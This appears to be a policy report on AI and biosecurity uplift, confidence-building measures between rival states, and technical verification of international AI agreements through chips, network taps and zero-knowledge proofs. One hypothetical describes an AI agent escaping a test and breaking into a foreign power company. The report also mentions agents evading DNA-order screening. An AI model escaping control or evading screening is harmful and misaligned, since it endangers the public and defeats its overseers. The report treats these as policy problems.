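Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices evidently did not make the best use of them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*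 (2026), compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and notebooks and found that the models often gave wrong advice. A lack of tacit knowledge is therefore not the only explanation for what stopped the novices in the laboratory. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

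If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, bad planning was a large part of the barrier in this task, and better models can fix it.

Models have improved at this since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back and cope better with badly worded questions. Future trials with more advanced models could therefore find a larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading DNA-order screening and automating laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*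 reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 routine tasks but still had weaknesses.

Newer models still have trouble deciding which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria for choosing the next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that the models had relevant knowledge they were not using. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

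Even a novice who finished every task in the trial would have been far from having a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. An attacker would also have to produce a dangerous agent in quantity and spread it.

In another respect the trial may understate the danger, because it recruited only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Someone with a few years of training could do both, so AI might help that person more than it helped the volunteers.

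## The record of information-sharing between rivals

The players in the war games had to guess what their opponents intended, but real governments can ask, and since the 1960s rivals have set up several channels for doing so. Some of these arrangements, such as hotlines, only share information, while others also forbid dangerous manoeuvres or require weapons to be destroyed. A hotline can work perfectly without reducing either side's weapons, so it makes little sense to fault it for failing to end an arms race.

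### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to install a direct teletype hotline, and they exchanged about 20 messages on it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the crew, not to join the war. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would otherwise have misread the flight, but a hotline costs so little that preventing one such mistake in decades would justify it.

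A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call about a Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes a perverse incentive: the more Americans stress the importance of the line, the better China can signal resolve by ignoring it.

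Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow routinely notify each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile, and give the launch and impact areas. A radar crew that expects a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack, provided the notice reaches the crew. In January 1995, Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar operators, and after the launch President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase for authorising a nuclear strike.

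### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft made mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May a Soviet bomber crashed while flying close passes over an American aircraft carrier, killing the bomber's crew. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the two navies signed an agreement in May 1972.

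The agreement bans simulated attacks, requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, and requires warnings of dangerous exercises. Each navy takes its complaints directly to the other, and the two navies meet every year to review them. The agreement therefore restrains behaviour as well as sharing information, but it does not limit how many ships either side has or where on the high seas they may go.

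*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures come from an earlier article, and the general easing of tension in those years could explain part of the fall. The navies' behavior in crises is better evidence. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident.

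The yearly meetings also continued after relations worsened. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the landing ship *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the meetings existed to deal with such violations. The Americans attended but skipped the lavish social events. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

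In 1983 the American navy secretary said Soviet crews had stopped practices the Americans had complained about, and American pilots had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. The American admiral in charge recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and said they did (Naval Historical Foundation, *Trust Began with a Lie*, 2016).

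The agreement has not prevented every collision. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately struck American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's whole territory. Officers from the host country rode along, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures. Members flew 1,500 missions between 2002 and October 2019, or about 85 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. The United States flew 13 missions in 2009, 12 of them over Russia (Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*).

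The United States had better pictures from its own satellites than from Open Skies flights, but could not show them freely. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that Open Skies information was critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and that governments can share such information without exposing their intelligence sources.

The Open Skies Treaty broke down through a series of retaliations. After a Polish flight took a long zigzag route over the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad in 2014, Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometres, citing the safety of civilian aircraft. The United States responded with its own restrictions (The Wilson Quarterly, 2021). The Trump administration also accused Russia of using its flights to identify infrastructure targets in America and Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies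 Treaty* (2021), and left the treaty in November 2020.

Russia then feared that America's allies would pass their pictures on to Washington. It demanded a written promise that they would not, and 16 European members rejected the ultimatum, Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, so the treaty that remained was mostly used by friendly countries to photograph one another's territory.

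### Biological returns and the network that listens for nuclear tests

The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention involve far more countries but reveal much less. A record 113 countries filed returns in 2024, equal to about 60 per cent of the present membership (CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025)). The share probably rose in 2025, as 102 governments had filed by mid-August, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier.

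Few people read the returns. The convention's support unit polled about 60 officials who prepare them, and 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at another country's, while 7 per cent said they did so regularly. About 65 per cent of the 2025 returns were closed to the public, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Independent experts who might study those returns therefore cannot see them.

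Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and experts for *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) and concluded that the returns have not meaningfully raised confidence that states comply. This is unsurprising, since the Soviet Union began filing in 1987 while Biopreparat was still developing weapons. But preparing the returns helped governments, because officials had to find out which laboratories their country had and who was in charge of them. In August 2026 members were still arguing over updates to the forms, and Russia wanted members to consider its proposal that states report their military laboratories abroad (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

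The network that monitors nuclear tests gives all member governments access to the same data, and it does not rely on what they choose to report. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 stations and laboratories around the world, and about nine-tenths of them are running. Seismometers detect shaking in the ground, underwater microphones detect sound in the sea, and other sensors detect low-frequency sound in the air. Further stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake slides rock along a fault, so the two produce different seismic waves. Radioactive xenon can then show that an explosion was nuclear.

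The stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but they are less reliable for very small ones. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The organisation that runs the network replied that it had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but the network can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other required states have not ratified it, but its monitoring network already supplies data. Governments keep the network running partly because it has other uses. Since the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, it has sent data to tsunami warning centres. Scientists have used it to track fallout from Fukushima, a meteor that exploded over Russia and the songs of blue whales. A country that hosts stations can still cut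 off their data, as Russia appeared to do in August 2019, when several of its radiation stations stopped transmitting after a deadly accident with a nuclear-powered missile.

### Paying to destroy a rival's weapons

In November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The yearly budget grew from $400 million to more than $1 billion across three departments (Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*). These are the main totals as of May 2013, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013):

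| Item | Number in about 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 (deactivated) |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |

Deactivating a warhead means taking it off its missile or bomber, not necessarily dismantling it. Russia had also promised many of these cuts in treaties and could not afford to keep everything it had inherited, so the programme accounts for only part of the total. It probably contributed most where money and speed mattered most. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all given up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996.

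Soviet experiments had left plutonium in tunnels at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, where scavengers were breaking in to steal copper cable. Securing the plutonium depended on Russia sharing secrets. Russian scientists told their American and Kazakh colleagues where to look, and the three countries had sealed up the material by 2012. Russia let the main agreement for this cooperation lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining nuclear security work after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea.

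### Commercial satellites and volunteer analysts

Outsiders can sometimes learn what a government will not share. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with the Middlebury Institute, searched commercial satellite images of Chinese deserts and found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen. A few weeks later, two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found another field near Hami. China had announced neither field, and the Pentagon later counted about 300 silos in three fields. The images could not show how many silos would hold missiles, but anyone could check the count by looking at the same places.

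Researchers using open sources had greatly overestimated the same arsenal ten years earlier. A team of Georgetown University students, led by the former Pentagon official Phillip Karber, spent three years studying China's missile tunnels through satellite images, Chinese websites and a television drama. In 2011 they suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most specialists thought it had a few hundred. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the high estimates to a 1995 internet post. As late as 2024, the Pentagon put the total in the low 600s.

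Confirming that a tunnel exists does not show what is inside it, and repeating one wrong number in ten places in a database makes it look well supported. Volunteers also depend on companies that governments can pressure. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme.

### Does sharing work only between friends?

Sceptics object that rivals share information only when relations are already good, and that sharing at other times is a cover for spying. If the first objection were right, sharing arrangements that began when relations were poor should be rare and short-lived.

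| Tool | Relations when it began | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Poor, eight months after the Cuban crisis | Still exists, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that it was not in use |
| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Improving, during the Vietnam War | Reviews continued in the 1980s, and the two navies met in 2021 |
| Indian and Pakistani lists of nuclear sites, agreed in 1988 | Hostile | Exchanged every January since 1992, even after the fighting of 1999 and 2025 |
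| US–Russian military line for Syria, 2015 | Bad, a year after Russia seized Crimea | Officers used it regularly for years |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | Good | Largely ended in Russia by 2015 |
| Open Skies, signed in 1992 | Good | The United States and Russia left |

Of the six tools, the two that began when relations were best, Open Skies and Nunn–Lugar, are the ones that collapsed. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the list leaves out proposals that never got started, such as Eisenhower's original Open Skies plan, which Khrushchev rejected in 1955 as a spying scheme. Still, rivals clearly don't have to be friendly to share information. The more modest tools probably lasted because they revealed little that the other side could not already see, whereas the two that collapsed gave foreigners access to territory and military sites.

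A working hotline between rivals does not guarantee honest answers. In February 2018, American officers in Syria used their hotline with the Russian military to ask about a force advancing on an American position. The Russians said the force was not theirs. American aircraft then killed many of the attackers, who included Russian mercenaries.

The complaint about spying is partly true. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials openly value AI talks with China for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Learning about a rival is the purpose of such talks, so this alone is no reason to refuse them. A better test, from Coe and Vaynman's model, is whether the information would make an attack easier. A launch notice hardly would, though a list of nuclear sites might. India and Pakistan exchange such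 lists, but they have also promised not to attack the sites on them.

### Extending the tools to robots and AI

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, considers confidence-building measures for military AI. One is an incidents agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 agreement. States could agree on signals that identify a vehicle as uncrewed, on safe distances, and on whom to call after a collision. A Chinese navy crew showed the need for such rules in December 2016, when it seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and kept it for five days.

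The 1972 agreement worked partly because captains did not want to lose their own crews. Drones weaken that motive, and Lin-Greenberg's players were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. Publishing exact rules would also help a rival exploit them. If a rival knew that a robot boat fired warning shots at 500 metres, its ships could harass the boat from 510 metres.

Pedrozo opposed even an ordinary incidents agreement with China because much of the harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a pact between navies would not cover, and because China disputed the American navy's right to gather intelligence near its coast. These objections still apply, but his argument that China's navy was too weak to treat as an equal is outdated, since it now has more ships than America's. The two countries have had non-binding rules for encounters since 2014, and their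 officers reviewed them in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body for AI accidents, modelled on the two countries' 1998 agreement on maritime safety. The body would define what counts as an incident, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The 1998 agreement gave officers a place to discuss the Hainan collision, but China suspended the talks from August 2022 to April 2024 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan.

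A warning about AI is also hard to believe. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company and Washington reports that the agent escaped from a test. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Regular reports of minor accidents would help, because each side could learn how often the other's reports are accurate. Logs from the test would also help, but sharing them could reveal how the system works. Cryptography might avoid this by letting one side prove a fact about the logs without handing them over.

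The biological returns failed because hardly anyone studies them, and public tools for joint analysis could help with that. The nuclear test network gives its members software as well as data, so a small country can run its own analysis instead of accepting a great power's. Similar tools could combine satellite images, trade records and outbreak reports, and show the source of every claim. They would have to guard against planted data, and they could help an attacker as readily as an analyst. Discussing the returns together would be an easy first step, and 77 per cent of the officials in the support unit's poll saw value in it.

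### US–China talks on military AI

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI safety resumed after a summit in Beijing in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Chinese summary referred to continuing to talk and keeping AI under human control.

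Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, since they limit neither country's AI and come with no verification. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that some Americans want more, citing McGuire, the defender of chip controls, who hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Brookings objects that this would turn a dialogue about risk into an arms control negotiation. Among the older tools, the modest ones lasted, which favours starting with the narrower aim of a dialogue about risk.

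The Chinese and US militaries also have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth session in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit that also produced the statement on nuclear risks, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent did not say what makes an action major, what the human has to do, or how either side would check, so an officer who approves a target every 72 seconds would satisfy the promise as he described it.

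## Tests of new ways to verify without revealing secrets

Trump and Xi's promise about military AI is hard to check because each government would have to show a rival how its systems work. Nuclear scientists have faced the same problem for decades, since an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to be sure it is real may also learn how to build one.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

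American and Russian inspectors have counted missiles, bombers and covered warheads. But no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). A treaty that required such verification would need a way to detect decoys, since a government could hand over a fake warhead for destruction and keep the real one.

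Inspectors could check a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host would know exactly what a fake must contain. A stricter method compares each object with a reference warhead that both sides trust. In many designs, a computer takes the measurements and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host worries that the computer secretly stores the data, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light. Neither side can easily rule out such tampering, because a modern chip has millions of parts too small to X-ray.

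A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* and explained it with marbles. Suppose the host has two bags of 60 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. (The numbers here are invented.) The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Each bucket in the tenth pair holds 4,317 marbles, and the host pours one bag into each.

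The inspector counts 4,377 marbles in both buckets, so the bags match. The inspector cannot work out the 60 without knowing the 4,317. A host who had rigged one pair to hide a mismatch would succeed only if the inspector left that pair until last. The chance of that is one in ten, and three rounds would cut it to one in a thousand.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a version that counts neutrons, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to rig. The host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles. The preload and the bubbles made by neutrons that pass through a genuine object should add up to about 1,200, the count with no object in the way. For example, if a genuine object produces 500 bubbles, the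 preload is 700. A fake that produces 650 would bring the total to 1,350, well outside the normal random variation of about 35. An inspector who sees about 1,200 bubbles in every detector learns only that the objects match.

A cheating host could prepare a preload to match a fake, so the inspector randomly assigns the preloaded sets to the objects. With ten objects and a test that misses 10 per cent of mismatches, a cheating host would escape detection 19 per cent of the time in one round and about 4 per cent in two.

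Philippe and colleagues used steel and aluminium cubes under a metal hood to stand in for warheads, with no nuclear material. They tested the cubes at one angle and one neutron energy. The genuine arrangement passed, and the test clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The fourth, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline.

Kowitt and colleagues have since tested uranium. They send a pulse of neutrons through the object and time each neutron's arrival two metres away, which shows its energy. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of one particular energy, which arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. A circuit counts the neutrons that arrive around that time and those that arrive in a later period, when uranium absorbs few. The inspector sees only these two counts. A uranium foil of secret thickness hides how much uranium the object contains. The ratio of the counts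 was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors.

The circuit has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, all large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 carry the sensitive signal. The inspectors could also supply ten copies and let the host dismantle eight. If two were rigged, the chance that the host would leave both intact is 1 in 45.

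The device is still far from field use. The neutron source was unstable, and the main result comes from the two days when it was stable. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that every such method also needs a reference warhead known to be authentic. Inspectors might get one by taking the warhead from a randomly chosen missile in service.

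Politics has also held the work back. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 newsletter article from the American Physical Society, reported little progress since 2014 and little need for it. No treaty required such a device then or requires one now.

### Why inspectors would look at computing hardware

An AI model is a file, which anyone with access can copy. The chips that train the best models are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so most plans for checking an AI agreement start with them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their plan to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Developers would declare what their chips had done, and inspectors would check four things:

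- The declared work happened as described.
- It followed the rules.
- The declared datacentres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared datacentre.

A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch three kinds of violation 90 per cent of the time but a fourth only 30 per cent of the time, the cheat will choose the fourth.

The declarations would include training data and the model's weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing them on computers that the inspectors supply and run, in a building where the host controls the exits and the cables. The computers could take in a large amount of data while releasing little more than a pass or fail result.

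They describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it works | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they ran | False declarations and undeclared work | Chip security has a poor record, and fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
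| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat random parts of the declared work | Results that nobody can reproduce, and chips working harder than declared | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
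| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, perhaps for a reward | Anything the staff know about | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Any violation, including hidden datacentres | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

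The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

The taps and sensors might require millions of devices, one for each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes tapping the link between a datacentre and the outside world. That would take far fewer devices, but the design is still schematic.

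### Chips that report their location and their work

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

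*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would help enforce chip export rules but would not show what a chip is doing.

A chip can sign a statement of which program it ran. Nvidia's H100 already has a feature of this kind, meant to protect cloud customers' data from the company that owns the computers. Britain's AI Security Institute has used similar technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But the H100's feature does not protect against an owner who physically attacks the chip, and in an arms agreement the owner is the party that might cheat. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's related technologies.

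### Proving that a model produced an answer

A mathematical proof lets the inspector check a model's answer without trusting the developer's chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that binds the developer to those weights without revealing them. Software then turns the model's arithmetic into equations and produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular answer. The inspector's computer tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation is almost certain to fail.

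The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to make. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one response from a 13-billion-parameter model processing 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The processing itself takes about 53 trillion operations, which an H100 chip can do in well under a second.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for its own system and 0.56 for another system, FlashProve. At those rates, the 803-second proof would take roughly 13 to 20 seconds. Part of the improvement comes from faster chips. Sable's proofs do not yet guarantee secrecy, though FlashProve's do.

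Inspectors would need proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose a company commits to all its answers but uses a banned model for 1 per cent of those it attributes to an approved one. Proofs of 300 answers, chosen at random after the company has committed, would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. At 15 seconds each, the proofs would take 75 minutes on one machine, compared with 67 hours at zkLLM's speed.

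Another method needs even less computation because it checks a random path through the model instead of the whole calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method rests on weaker assumptions and discloses the weights along the path. Without specialised chips, full proofs are still slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured average times of 104 to 526 seconds for three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with only 16 tokens.

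Proving how a model was trained is harder than proving how it produced a single answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof for a 512-token sample on a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds, after a commitment to the weights that takes about half an hour. Companies train such models on trillions of tokens, so inspectors could check only a tiny sample. Even faster proofs would cover only the work a developer declares, so inspectors would still need sensors or informants to find out what else the chips did.

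### What is ready and what is still an idea

Ansari used published evidence to rate the 20 mechanisms. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
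| Needs research, with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proof of training, off-switches, attestation that could withstand a state |
| Idea only | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

The tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least developed. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on owners who disguise their work. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If chip makers started now, the chips would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034.

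Ansari argues that the chips need only show when someone has interfered with them, as the IAEA's seals do, and do not have to be tamper-proof. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so to thousands without leaving traces would be much harder. The greater danger is a flaw that someone introduces during design or manufacture, because every chip would then have it.

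### Why chips are harder to track than uranium

Unlike enriched uranium, AI chips don't give off radiation or leave traces that inspectors can sample, and a rack of them looks much like any other rack of computers. A very large datacentre can be detected by its heat and electricity use, but neither shows what it is computing.

The amount of computing that matters also changes over time. Physics sets roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same significant quantity for decades. But the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as algorithms improve, and each operation gets cheaper. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take a hundredth of that in just over four years.

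Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computing can hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They want verification to cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spreads. This aim is more modest than that of nuclear safeguards, which are meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb.

### An inspection agency and a draft treaty

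Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would monitor AI and share its benefits. It would grow in stages, from joint safety tests to agreed safeguards and then trial inspections of datacentres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that comply with the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a chip registry and random audits, and later add security features to the chips.

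The reward would appeal to countries that must import chips. It would have less influence on the United States, whose companies design most chips. China might find it attractive because American rules now keep most advanced chips out, but the appeal would fade as China's own chips improve. The United States would also have to be willing to sell to a rival that passed inspection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt instead. Under this draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council that other powers could join. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1,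 a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, these chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the larger sites. Because better algorithms would gradually make the limits useless, the treaty would also restrict research.

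A size limit is easier to check than a rule about what a model may learn, because inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of a training run. But it would stop useful projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and the American lead, might leak secrets and could help authoritarian governments. They consider this better than a race they expect to end in disaster, and they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Belfield's agency would require less of governments, but it would have to examine what large training runs produce, and the tools for that are less developed.

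### Hidden datacentres, small experiments and distrusted chips

Satellites can miss a datacentre that is underground or inside an ordinary-looking building. Baker and colleagues would therefore track random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and look for informants among the staff and suppliers that a secret site would need. Tracking could work for new chips, but millions are already in use, and even Nvidia struggled to trace Megaspeed's chips. Scher and colleagues would use police and intelligence agencies to find existing chips, but they would surely miss some.

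A full list of datacentres would also show an adversary what to attack, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies here too. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both countries had submarines that could survive an attack on those bases, while a country that declared all its large datacentres would have no others to fall back on.

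Small experiments are the hardest problem for the draft treaty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of computers that size, but replies that many ideas fail when researchers try them on a larger scale, and larger trials are easier to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most would probably obey a law.

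Scher lists 28 ways to check on such research, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and AI that reviews a company's code. Some would mean watching scientists closely, and Scher accepts that some may be undesirable. The methods would also be less useful if AI systems did most of the research, since anyone can copy a program and run it in secret. This problem is less serious for an agreement that covers only the largest projects.

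A government may not trust the company that makes the chips or the country where that company is based. China could suspect an American chip of containing a hidden off-switch, and the United States could suspect a Chinese chip of keeping false records. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest publishing the design of the security parts or developing them jointly. Failing that, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results.

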